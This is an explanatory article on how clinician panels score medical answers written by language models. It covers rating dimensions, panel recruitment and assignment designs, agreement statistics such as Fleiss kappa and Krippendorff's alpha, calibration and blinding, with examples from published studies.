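# Clinician panels grading medical answers from language models: rating scales, panel design and Fleiss kappa

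## What clinician panels do and why their agreement is measured

A clinician panel is a group of doctors, nurses or other health professionals who read and score medical answers. Researchers use these panels to judge large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each panel member, called a rater, usually gives an answer several scores, one for each quality, or dimension, that the researchers are studying. The most common dimension is factual correctness (whether the medical statements are true). Another is contextual relevance (whether the answer suits the question and the person asking). The scale often runs from 1 to 5.

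The researchers then combine the raters' scores into a result for the model. Some also report how much the raters agreed, often using Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

Multiple-choice exams don't need clinician panels or measures of agreement, because a computer can check each answer against the correct letter. Language models now do very well on these exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions, and the two best models got 94.7% right on a set drawn from the US licensing exam. But patients who type questions into a chatbot don't supply answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options and let the models write their own answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a smaller drop, from 76.9% with options to 57.0% when the model had to name the diagnosis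 unaided. Some of the larger drop may come from the marking, since Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model decide which free-text answers were correct, and a stricter or more lenient judge would have changed the figure.

That judge was there because free text is hard to mark mechanically. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, and an answer can name the right drug but get the dose wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer fill-in-the-blank questions from a set of German medical flashcards, each with a reference answer (an answer accepted as correct). Their sample deliberately included 3,040 questions for which no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word. A program that compares strings of text would have failed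 every answer to those questions, but physicians accepted 59.2% of the best model's answers as correct. Longer answers, such as a paragraph of advice to a patient, would almost never match a reference word for word.

The panel judges whether an answer in unfamiliar wording is still right and whether what it leaves out matters. A language model can attempt the same judgments, but researchers then have to check them against clinicians' judgments, so they still need a panel. The drawback of using a panel is that its members' judgments differ.

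### One answer from question to score

In a hypothetical but typical study, a research team collects 100 questions that patients ask about their medicines, including whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A language model answers that an occasional dose is usually fine, that regular use can raise blood pressure, and that the patient should ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen for more than a few days. The team removes anything that would reveal which model wrote the answer, then sends the answer to five clinicians, who work independently and follow the same written instructions.

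The five raters give the answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 for factual correctness. The rater who gave the 3 did so because the answer doesn't mention the kidneys, which the two drugs together can harm.

To check agreement, the team counts the pairs of raters who gave the same score. For this answer, three of the ten pairs among the five raters match. One answer is weak evidence of agreement, so the team repeats the count for all 100 answers and corrects the total for chance, which gives the kappa. The team also averages the five scores for each answer, which gives 4.0 here. The mean of these averages over all 100 answers is the model's published score for factual correctness. The team then repeats the whole calculation for contextual relevance.

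Scores of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 would also have a mean of 4.0. A reader who sees only the mean cannot tell the two cases apart. In medicine the difference can be serious, because the 2 may come from the one rater who noticed a danger. This is the basic reason to report agreement alongside the score.

Studies differ in how they run these panels. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians label each answer as correct or incorrect, rather than use a five-point scale, or abstain if they lacked the expertise. The physicians could see the reference answer, and they did not discuss the task or practise together beforehand. All ten rated the answers to a shared set of 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each of the other 3,600 questions, and another physician added a vote if those two had not settled every answer. The majority label was used as the result. The accuracy figures exclude the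 374 of 19,000 answers (2.0%) that never reached a majority.

On the shared core, two physicians who both gave a verdict agreed 84.1% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after correcting for chance, averaged 0.612 over all the pairs. The physicians disagreed on about one comparison in six, which is a fair amount for a task with only two substantive labels and the accepted answer on the screen. They barely agreed on how difficult each question was, with a coefficient of 0.208 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the same ten people can be fairly consistent on one dimension and close to useless on another, a study needs an agreement figure for each dimension.

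Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, recommend a procedure that involves more discussion, called QUEST. It has three phases. In the first, the team decides what the model is for, who will use it and what would count as success, then chooses dimensions, raters and a sample of answers, and trains the raters. In the second, the raters score the answers and the team tests their agreement. If agreement is poor, the panel discusses the problem cases, the team revises the instructions and retrains the raters, and everyone rates again until they reach a consensus, for example a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Once they do, the team moves to the third phase and calculates a mean or median score for each dimension.

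Philipp and colleagues reported agreement as a finding about how physicians judge on their own, while QUEST treats it more like a requirement raters must meet before grading. A kappa of 0.7 after several rounds of discussion shows that these raters could learn to apply one rule consistently, but it is weaker evidence about how clinicians who took no part in those discussions would have scored the same answers.

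### Reliability and validity

Agreement figures are evidence of reliability, which is whether other clinicians would give the same score if they had the same answer and instructions. Whether the score is right is a separate question, called validity.

In a well-known case from cardiology, clinicians shared a view that was wrong. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and drugs such as flecainide suppress them. Doctors therefore prescribed these drugs to heart attack survivors without verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden death, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators* recounts that clinicians in the 1980s were optimistic about this approach. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared 755 patients on flecainide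 or the related drug encainide with 743 on placebo. The investigators stopped it early, when patients had been followed for an average of ten months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm and 2.5 times the risk of death from any cause.

If a panel of cardiologists had scored an answer recommending flecainide for such a patient in 1988, the year before the trial's results, many of them would probably have given it a 4 or a 5. Their agreement would have looked excellent even though the advice was dangerous.

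Raters can also agree because they share a scoring habit rather than a belief. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how hospitals and nursing homes assess their staff, describes an appraisal scale on which independent raters agreed closely, but their scores bunched at the lenient end, so the agreement may have reflected a common bias. If clinicians all graded fluent, confident prose leniently, they would agree for the same reason.

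Validity is much harder to check than reliability, because checking it requires something outside the panel to compare the scores with. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* explains that radiologists' grades of image quality often have no reference standard, so researchers study the raters' consistency instead. Unlike a flashcard, a patient's question about two of their own medicines usually has no reference answer, so the panel's score becomes the standard and its validity depends only on the raters' competence.

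Agreement still matters because low agreement undermines validity, even though high agreement cannot establish it. If five clinicians give the same answer a 1, a 2, a 3, a 4 and a 5, at most one of them has the right score. Sometimes the task causes the disagreement. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each judged the same five medical claims against the same research abstracts. Agreement was low on everything they had to label, even though the team had revised the task over several rounds of expert feedback. The team concluded that the task might not measure what it was supposed to measure. They warn against generalising from such a small sample, but the same reasoning applies to rating scales. When competent people with the same evidence keep disagreeing, there may be no single correct score.

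Statisticians also distinguish agreement from reliability, which medical papers often blur. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* describes agreement as the degree to which scores are identical, and reliability as how well the scores distinguish one item from another. If every rater gives every answer a 5, agreement is perfect, but the scores don't show which answers are better. This is a practical concern with language models, because a good model may produce very few answers that deserve less than a 4.

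### What published studies do

Three reviews describe current practice. The most detailed, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), covers 71 studies, published between 2023 and July 2025, in which people scored health answers from language models. "Reliability" in the title means the trustworthiness of the answers, not agreement between raters. The review groups what the raters judged under six headings: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Most of the headings cover several narrower qualities. The table adds up the review's counts for the most common of these, along with contextual appropriateness, the nearest match to contextual relevance.

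| Quality that raters judged | Heading | Studies, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Accuracy | 45 |
| Ease of understanding | Clarity | 27 |
| Coverage of the essential points | Completeness | 23 |
| Usable guidance | Relevance | 20 |
| Response to what the user asked | Relevance | 17 |
| Sufficient information, without omissions | Completeness | 13 |
| Match with clinical guidelines | Accuracy | 12 |
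| Potential for harm | Safety | 12 |
| Fit with the user's circumstances | Relevance | 8 |

Only 12 studies asked raters about potential harm, which is surprisingly few for medical advice. Yang and colleagues found that some studies used "usefulness" for what others would call relevance, completeness or clarity, so two panels that report a "usefulness" score may have measured different things. Five studies did not define their dimensions at all.

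Most panels were small. Of the 71 studies, 22 used one or two raters, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more, while three did not make the panel's composition clear. In 51 studies, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. At least 24 studies used a five-point scale, the most common format. Others used scales of 3, 4, 6, 10 or 12 points, and 23 used a scoring scheme that the researchers had written for that one study, so the same score can mean different things in different studies.

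Tam and colleagues based QUEST on a review of 142 studies up to February 2024. Most of these had 20 or fewer raters and 100 or fewer answers, and studies with more raters tended to have fewer answers. Panels were smallest for systems meant to support clinical decisions, where one might most want a large panel. These studies had a median of two raters and 22 answers. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified raters are scarce and expensive, which seems likely.

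Tam and colleagues also checked for blinding, meaning that raters do not know whether a person or a language model wrote an answer. Without it, a rater with strong feelings about AI may judge an answer by who wrote it. Only 41 of the 142 studies (29%) stated that their raters were blinded. Another 20 used unblinded raters, and 80 gave no information. Agreement statistics were even rarer. They counted five studies that used Cohen's kappa and three that used the intraclass correlation coefficient, a related measure for numerical scores, compared with 17 that used a t-test, a standard way to compare two averages.

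Newer models have replaced most of those in these two reviews, including the versions of ChatGPT that appeared in 70 of the 71 studies Yang and colleagues examined. The panels' scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model can do. The studies are still good evidence about method, because a panel of three with an undefined scale has the same weaknesses whichever model it rates.

Newer studies also often omit agreement figures. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 studies that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026, all of medical systems that look up documents, such as clinical guidelines, before the model writes its answer. People evaluated the output in 94 of these studies, but only 26 of the 94 reported inter-rater reliability. Some of the other 68 may have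 had a single rater, and so no agreement to measure, while others may have calculated a figure and not reported it. Readers of those 68 studies cannot tell whether a second clinician would have given the same scores.

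## Choosing the clinicians and assigning answers to them

Two panels can score the same answers on the same scale and get different results if, for example, one consists of cardiologists from a single hospital and the other of family doctors from ten towns. Even with the same clinicians, kappa depends on how many raters see each answer and on what they do when an answer is outside their field. A research team has to make these choices before rating starts, because most are hard to change afterwards.

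### Where the raters come from

The easiest raters to find are colleagues. A team based in a hospital already knows that its doctors are licensed, and it can explain the task to them in person and chase late scores. But people who work together share habits, because they follow the same local protocols and often learned from the same senior doctors. Suppose the doctors at one hospital never allow ibuprofen with lisinopril. Five of them might all give the answer about that combination a 2, while five doctors elsewhere would mostly give it a 4. The first panel would have excellent agreement, but a reader could not tell how much of it came from medical knowledge and how much from the hospital's habits.

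Many teams do the rating themselves. All ten physicians in the German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues were co-authors. Authors are motivated, which matters when the work is long, and nine of the ten had 1,000 questions each, with five answers to every question. Whether authorship biases the scores depends mostly on what is being rated. These ten were grading models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, so they had little reason to favour any of them. Authors who built the model they are rating do have a reason, and blinding only partly solves this, because someone who has worked on a model for a year may well recognise its style. Such a team needs some raters with no stake in the result, and should publish those raters' scores separately.

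Outside raters usually have to be paid, and rates vary widely. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid six physicians from the freelancing website Upwork $25 an hour. For *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten physicians through a commercial labelling company, Centaur Labs, and paid $200 an hour to those in the United States and $125 to the others. A higher fee widens the pool of doctors who will consider the job, but it doesn't guarantee more careful ratings. The team has to check that any paid rater is a doctor with the experience they claim, and that they are reading the answers rather than clicking through them.

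*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough check of credentials among these studies. Its raters compared pairs of answers from three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for doctors. The recruiters started from a commercial database of US physicians and took each physician's specialty from the national registry of health providers. They also dropped 18 ratings that took less than ten seconds.

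Recruiting strangers by email is difficult because nearly all of them ignore the invitation. Of 12,000 physicians invited, 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) finished, and nobody knows how the other 98.8% would have rated the answers. OpenEvidence also sent the emails and ran the survey, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Physicians who already use OpenEvidence might favour its answers because they recognise them or are used to them, so Feng and colleagues sensibly recruited both users (78 of those who finished) and non-users (71) and compared the two groups. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among non-users, but they still preferred its answers on clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Familiarity therefore probably explains part of the lead, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

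Trainees are cheaper than specialists and easier to recruit in large numbers. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to make a medical language model safer, paid 160 physicians in 14 specialties to review questions and answers. Of these reviewers, 47% were residents (doctors in specialist training) in their first or second year, and another 43% were residents in their third year or later. Residents can certainly spot a wrong dose, but they have seen fewer patients come to harm from advice that seemed sound, and may be slower to mark down an answer that matches the textbook. They might also agree with each other more than senior doctors do, because they have studied the same textbooks more recently. A paper should therefore state each rater's stage of training, since "physician" covers too wide a range to be informative.

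### Matching raters to questions

The main argument for giving kidney questions to kidney specialists is that a rater who doesn't know the field can only judge whether an answer sounds right, and language models are very good at sounding right. Feng and colleagues matched questions to specialists across 30 specialties, and invited clinicians from each specialty in proportion to its share of the questions.

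Matching did not produce close agreement. When two physicians compared the same two answers, their preferences fell within one point of each other on a five-point scale about three-quarters of the time, a generous definition of agreement. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as smaller disagreements, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. Lack of specialist knowledge is therefore not the only reason clinicians disagree, and I would not expect hiring specialists alone to raise a poor kappa very much.

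Strict matching also limits the design. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of second opinions from language models, used six physicians who each covered several neighbouring specialties, and gave them only cases from their own fields. If a panel has only one kidney specialist, each kidney answer gets a single expert score, so agreement can't be measured. Feng and colleagues add that matching probably gives the best ratings of accuracy but may give worse ratings of clinical utility. That is plausible when the answer's intended user is not a specialist.

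For common problems, generalists are often the better judges. Gourabathina and colleagues asked ten physicians to decide whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The researchers did not match cases to specialties, because all ten physicians worked in general or acute care and made such decisions routinely. Fleiss kappa on the original cases was 0.67 for managing at home, 0.79 for a visit and 0.73 for tests and referrals. Yes-or-no decisions are easier to agree on than five-point scores, so a panel grading answers should not be expected to match these figures, but they show that generalists can be consistent about questions they face every day.

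Some dimensions need raters who aren't doctors. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians rated how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to a patient. Doctors can only guess at this, because they already know what terms like "renal impairment" mean. Nurses are good judges of answers about dressing a wound or living with a catheter, because they do most of the teaching on these topics. In Yang and colleagues' review, nine of the 45 public health studies and none of the 26 clinical studies had panels that mixed clinicians with other people, including patients and members of the public.

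A team that includes patients as raters should give them their own dimensions to score and calculate their agreement separately. If patients and cardiologists both score factual correctness and the team calculates one kappa from all the scores, a low value may only mean that the patients didn't know the answer.

### Who rates which answers

Suppose a team has five clinicians to rate 300 answers, from three models that each answered the same 100 questions. In a crossed design, every clinician rates every answer, which takes 1,500 ratings for each dimension. In a split design, the team divides the answers among the clinicians, which takes only 600 ratings for each dimension if two clinicians rate each answer. The team can also combine the two designs by having everyone rate a shared core of answers and dividing up the rest.

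The table compares the workloads at four minutes per answer. This estimate is based on Bologna and colleagues' study, in which physicians took an average of 239 seconds to score a whole answer on three dimensions. The last column shows how many pairs of ratings the team can compare, with ten pairs for each answer that has five raters and one for each answer that has two.

| Design | Ratings per dimension | Answers per clinician | Hours per clinician | Pairs to compare |
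|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 1,500 | 300 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Shared core of 60, two raters for the rest | 780 | 156 | 10.4 | 840 |
| Split, two raters per answer | 600 | 120 | 8 | 300 |
| Shared core of 60, one rater for the rest | 540 | 108 | 7.2 | 600 |
| Split, one rater per answer | 300 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

At $200 an hour the crossed design costs $20,000 and the split design with two raters costs $8,000. At $25 an hour they cost $2,500 and $1,000.

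To set up a crossed design, the team only has to put the answers in a different random order for each clinician, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. A split design takes more planning:

1. Keep the three answers to each question together, so that the same people rate all three models on it.
2. List the possible pairs of clinicians. Five people make ten pairs.
3. Assign ten questions at random to each pair. Each clinician belongs to four pairs and so rates 40 questions, or 120 answers.
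4. Shuffle the order of the questions for each clinician, and the order of the models within each question.

To create a shared core that every clinician grades, the team first draws 20 questions at random, then applies the same steps to the other 80. The draw has to be random because if the team picks clear, short answers for the core, agreement there will be higher than on the rest.

The first step, having the same clinician rate all three models' answers, keeps the comparison between models fair. If a strict clinician rated most of one model's answers and a lenient clinician rated most of another's, the first model would look worse just because of who rated it. When one clinician rates all three, strictness affects them equally. The drawback is that a rater who has just read one answer will judge the next by comparison with it. Gourabathina and colleagues wanted to know whether changes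 in a patient's tone or gender altered the decision, so they never showed a physician two versions of the same case. A physician who saw both could have noticed the change and made the two decisions match.

Rotating the pairs matters too. Bologna and colleagues divided their six physicians into two fixed groups of three, and each group rated half of the 300 answers. Every answer got three ratings, but none was rated by both groups. If one group's scores are lower, the team can't easily tell whether its raters were stricter or its answers were worse. Rotating pairs or a shared core would create some overlap, which the team could use to check.

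### Which agreement statistics each design permits

Standard Fleiss kappa requires the same number of ratings for every answer, but the ratings don't have to come from the same people. It therefore works for both a crossed design and a split design with two raters per answer. Gourabathina and colleagues used it with three physicians per case, drawn from a pool of ten. If the whole panel grades a shared core of answers and fewer clinicians grade each of the others, the team can calculate Fleiss kappa on the core alone.

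Estimating Cohen's kappa for a pair of clinicians requires a good number of answers that both have rated. Each of the ten pairs shares 300 answers in the crossed design but only 30 in the split design, which is too few for a dependable estimate. A shared core, like the one Philipp and colleagues used, gives every pair the same answers to compare.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. It allows missing ratings and unequal numbers of raters, so a team can use it on all the answers in a mixed design, although an answer with only one rating does not affect the result.

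The right version of the intraclass correlation depends on how answers are assigned to clinicians. If every clinician rates every answer (a crossed design), the team can separate a clinician's general strictness from disagreement about particular answers. If a different set of clinicians rates each answer, the simplest version counts both as error. When only one clinician rates each answer, no statistic can measure agreement between raters, however many answers there are.

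The table's 600 pairs from a core of 60 answers carry less information than 600 pairs from 600 answers would, because one unusually confusing answer affects ten pairs at once.

### More raters or more answers

A team that can pay for 600 ratings could have five clinicians rate each of 120 answers or two clinicians rate each of 300. The better choice depends on what the team wants to learn.

Suppose 10% of the answers contain a dangerous omission, and each clinician has a 30% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. Among 300 answers, 30 have a dangerous omission, and two raters will catch about 15 of them. Among 120 answers, 12 have one, and five raters will catch about ten. Having two raters grade more answers therefore finds more examples to fix. But a team that counted only what its raters noticed would report a rate of 5% with two raters and about 8% with five, when the true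 rate is 10%, so having more raters per answer is better for estimating how often the model makes dangerous omissions.

Grading more answers makes a model's mean score depend less on which questions the team happened to ask, but it doesn't reduce the effect of which clinicians the team hired. If both members of a two-person panel are lenient, their average will be too high whether they grade 300 answers or 3,000.

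Feng and colleagues and Gourabathina and colleagues made nearly opposite choices about how many physicians to use and how much each should rate. The 149 physicians in the OpenEvidence comparison rated about eight pairs of answers each, while the ten triage physicians judged more than 730 cases each. One physician with unusual judgment could hardly have changed the result of the first study. In the second, each physician supplied about a tenth of all the decisions, but that gave the researchers enough data to check whether anyone's judgment was unusual.

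### Testing a rater against themselves

Clinicians also disagree with their own earlier scores. To measure this, a team has them grade some answers again, ideally a few weeks later and without telling them that the answers are repeats. If a clinician gives an answer a 3 in March and a 5 in April, training or specialty can't explain the difference. A panel whose members often contradict their own scores probably needs a clearer scale more than it needs different members.

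Teams tend to have clinicians re-rate too few answers. Bologna and colleagues had each physician rate six answers again at the end, and found that six were too few for firm conclusions. A clinician who gives the same score on five of six repeats has a self-agreement of 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. With 24 matches out of 30, the interval runs from 63% to 90%. Having five clinicians each re-rate 30 answers adds 150 ratings per dimension, a tenth of the workload of the crossed design.

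### An "outside my expertise" option

Even with careful matching, some answers will reach a clinician who can't judge them. Without a way to say so, the clinician has to guess, and on a five-point scale the natural guess is a 3. The team then can't tell whether a 3 means "partly correct" or "no idea".

When Philipp and colleagues gave physicians the option to abstain, the median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest, as one would hope if they were using it honestly. But physicians varied widely. On the hardest questions, rates for the middle half of the panel ranged from 7.5% to 41.3%. Some of that variation must reflect how much each physician knew, and some probably reflects how willing each was to admit a gap.

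Abstentions complicate the calculation of Fleiss kappa. If each of five clinicians abstains on 5% of answers, independently of the others, about 68 of the 300 answers will be missing at least one score. The standard formula can't use those answers as they are. The team can drop them, find substitute raters, or switch to Krippendorff's alpha. It could also treat "abstain" as a sixth category, but then two clinicians who both abstained would count as agreeing on the answer.

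Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of their agreement figure. This is reasonable, but abstentions were most common on hard questions, so the figure is weighted towards easier ones. When a panel allows abstentions, the abstention rate should therefore be reported with kappa. A team can also limit when raters may abstain, so that they don't use the option to avoid difficult decisions. In *AI Consilium*, physicians could mark an item "non-evaluable" only where the scoring rules allowed it.

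### An example with 18 experts

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) made most of these choices on a large scale in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They tested whether retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before the model answers, gives better medical answers. They took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam, and had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer each one with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers.

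Eighteen co-authors did the rating. The team divided the work by level of training rather than specialty: nine medical students judged the documents, and nine residents and fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) judged the answers. This was an efficient use of scarce raters, since checking which document a citation refers to takes patience more than clinical experience.

The total came to 80,502 annotations, or 80,482 in a revised version from December 2026. It is much larger than 800 because the team broke the work into small pieces. Each question had a list of statements that a good answer must contain, 1,925 in all, and the students compared every statement with each of the 16 passages that the system had retrieved for that question, which made 30,800 judgements. The table gives the other annotations and the agreement on a subset that two people rated independently.

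| Judgement | Raters | Total | Rated twice | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this passage support a required statement? | Students | 30,800 | 1,280 | 0.757 |
| Did this citation come from this passage? | Students | 26,032 | 416 | 0.926 |
| Is this statement in the answer true? | Residents and fellows | 15,970 | 972 | 0.512 |
| Does the answer contain this required statement? | Residents and fellows | 7,700 | 328 | 0.742 |

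About 71% of the annotations are judgements about documents, so the headline figure greatly overstates how much clinical grading took place. Fewer than 4% of the items were rated by two people. Agreement was also lowest on whether a statement was true, the judgement readers probably care about most. The 95% confidence interval for that alpha runs from 0.372 to 0.636. Four answers to one question contained about 80 statements on average, so 972 statements would correspond to about a dozen questions. If the subset did come from so few questions, a handful of difficult ones could have changed alpha considerably.

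Kim and colleagues accept that agreement on factuality was only moderate, but argue that their comparisons between models are still reliable because the same person rated all four answers to a question. The argument is good for differences in strictness, since a strict resident would mark down answers with and without retrieval alike. It works less well for mistakes about particular facts. If a resident wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and only one of the four answers contains the same mistake, the resident's error favours that answer. Such errors should partly cancel out over 200 questions, but the largest fall in factuality with retrieval was only about six percentage points, so the comparisons still call for some caution.

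In the revised version, the team tested an improved retrieval method and used two other rating designs. For 45 published clinical cases, one person rated each item, so agreement could not be measured. For 40 dermatology records, two residents rated every list of possible diagnoses without knowing which method had produced it, and a senior dermatologist settled their disagreements. Before adjudication, Cohen's kappa was 0.50 for whether a diagnosis was appropriate and 0.45 for whether the list missed a severe or urgent one. Although the residents came from the right specialty and rated the same short lists, they often disagreed about whether a severe or urgent diagnosis was missing.

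## Instructing the clinicians and setting the rating task

Two residents may disagree about whether a list of diagnoses leaves out an urgent one because they know different things or because they define "urgent" differently. A research team can't change what its raters know, but it can define the terms for them. It also decides what they see alongside each answer, whether they practise together first, and whether they judge whole answers or individual sentences. These choices affect both the scores and the kappa.

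### The codebook

Raters work from a codebook, a set of written instructions that defines each dimension, explains the scale and gives examples. The examples are often the most useful part. Philipp and colleagues gave their ten physicians a codebook that defined a correct answer as complete and medically precise. With only that definition, the physicians could still have disagreed about whether "O" was a correct answer when the question was which blood group is the universal donor. Under one of the codebook's examples, they had to accept "O negative" and reject "O" as too vague. Another example, which lists "liver" as a wrong answer to the question of which organ produces insulin, is less useful because physicians already know this.

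Long answers need more careful rules, especially about omissions. The answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril, for example, doesn't mention the kidneys. Bologna and colleagues defined correctness as agreement with current medical knowledge and rated the communication of risks separately, so this omission would lower the risk communication score but not the correctness score. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) included completeness in its definition of accuracy, so the same omission would lower the accuracy score. Either definition can work, but raters who aren't told which one to use will sometimes choose different ones.

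A single rule can also change the main result. Gu and colleagues tested five chatbots on 60 questions about painful diabetic neuropathy, a form of nerve damage that usually starts in the feet. Reviewers could mark an answer as unsafe only if it could plausibly cause harm in a specific way, for example by advising patients to soak numb feet in warm water. Vague or overconfident wording didn't count by itself. Under this rule, 28 of the 300 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. A panel allowed to flag anything misleading would almost certainly have flagged more.

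### Reference answers and guidelines

Some teams also show raters a reference answer. Philipp and colleagues provided one for orientation and told the physicians not to use it as a grading key. Longer answers need a longer reference. Gu and colleagues listed six elements that a good answer to each question should contain, such as when to seek professional help, and the reviewers gave each element 0, 1 or 2 points. For *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a suggested answer to each of 52 questions, with the guideline content behind it.

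The three surgeons in *ChatGPT’s and Claude’s responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis* had no fixed reference and judged accuracy from their own knowledge of the evidence. Scores given this way better reflect what surgeons think, but a rater who hasn't read the latest guideline may mark down a correct answer. A shared reference reduces that risk. It should also raise agreement, because every rater compares the answer with the same document. Part of a high kappa is then due to the document, and the raters would agree just as well if it were wrong, as the usual advice on flecainide once was.

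A team should finish its reference before generating any answers, so that the models' answers can't influence what the team thinks a good answer needs. Gu and colleagues locked their reference on 17 July 2026, three days after collecting the last answers and one day before scoring began. By then, one of the two people who developed the reference had run the answers through readability software. There is no sign that this affected the reference, but locking it before the first query would have removed the doubt.

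### Practice rounds and calibration

Even a good codebook has gaps that only appear in use, so many teams start with a pilot round in which raters score a few answers independently and the team looks for instructions the raters interpreted differently. The raters then discuss these differences in a calibration session and agree on a common approach. *LLMEval-Med* (2025), a benchmark for medical language models, describes both steps, along with a manual, an online training session and a later revision of the guidelines. The reviewers in Gu and colleagues' study practised on 25 answers to five questions outside the main set. The researchers rightly left these ratings out of the agreement figures, because people who have just discussed an answer will naturally agree about it.

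Practice answers have to include the hard cases, so it is safer to choose answers that contain the problems the team expects than to pick them at random. Tam and colleagues illustrate their QUEST procedure with a hypothetical emergency department, where the raters get two hours of training and a first round of ten model outputs. If 10% of outputs contain a particular kind of error, ten random outputs have a 35% chance of including no example of it. With 25 outputs, the chance is 7%.

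Calibration can change the scores as well as the agreement. In the ibuprofen example, the five raters' scores for factual correctness ranged from 3 to 5. Suppose the raters had met beforehand and decided that an answer that omits a serious risk can't score above 3. All five might then have given the ibuprofen answer a 3. If they had decided instead to ignore omissions whenever the answer sends the patient to a pharmacist, all five might have given it a 5. The panel would have agreed perfectly in both cases, but the mean scores would have differed by two points.

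Clinicians who missed the calibration meeting might have scored the answer quite differently. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the study. A hospital that wants to count answers without a required warning should calibrate, because all its raters need to apply the same rule. But if the hospital wants to know whether doctors in general would find the answers acceptable, calibration may remove the differences of opinion the hospital needs to measure.

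Gu and colleagues' calibrated reviewers reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.874 on safety, while Philipp and colleagues' physicians, who never calibrated, averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.612 on correctness. Calibration probably explains some of the gap, but Gu and colleagues' reviewers also all worked in pain medicine, rated answers about a single condition and had a narrow definition of "unsafe". To isolate the effect of calibration, a team would need the same raters to score similar answers before and after it.

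Researchers can also check the codebook by giving it to a clinician who missed the session. If that clinician agrees with the panel about as well as its members agree with each other, the written rules are probably sufficient. If not, the panel may be relying on things people said in the session, which other researchers can't reproduce.

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), which covers responses to counselling prompts, calibrating the experts took 40 hours, training the reviewers took 15 and the main rating took 163. Preparation made up a quarter of the hours and 38% of the $10,528 cost. The researchers started with seven reviewers and kept six, whose kappa for the models' responses averaged 0.67. Dropping a rater who often disagrees with the others will nearly always raise kappa, so a team that does this should also publish the kappa for the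 full panel.

### An example of a documented protocol

In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 20 questions about this rare autoimmune disease, which damages the optic nerves and spinal cord. They removed the models' names from the 120 answers, gave all the answers the same layout and assigned each one a random number.

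Three specialists each scored all 120 answers for accuracy, completeness, readability, safety and humanity (attention to the patient's feelings and circumstances). Before rating, they attended a training session and received a manual that described each dimension, with examples and advice on interpreting the answers. They saw the answers in different random orders, could not see each other's scores and were told not to talk to each other while rating.

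Agreement was highest for completeness, with a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.759, and lowest for humanity, at 0.535. That order is plausible, since checking whether an answer covers treatment is easier than judging whether it is kind enough.

Li and colleagues documented their protocol well, but it still has weaknesses. All three specialists came from the same hospital. They had also chosen the questions, keeping only those that all three had scored at least 4 out of 5 for importance and coverage. Because they had already agreed on what patients need to know, they would probably agree more about the answers than three specialists who didn't know each other. The methods section describes training but no practice round, so readers have no earlier scores for judging the training's effect.

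### Hiding who wrote the answer

Full blinding is still uncommon. Only six of the 24 studies reviewed in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* clearly reported it. Names and logos are easy to remove, but the team also has to remove phrases such as "as an AI" and give every answer the same font and layout.

Giving each answer a new random code and showing the answers in random order makes it harder for raters to form expectations about a particular model. Zheng and colleagues replaced the names of six chatbots with "Model 1" to "Model 6", and did not randomise the order of the six answers to each question. Over 52 questions, a rater could easily come to expect good answers from Model 2 and poor ones from Model 5 without knowing which chatbots they were.

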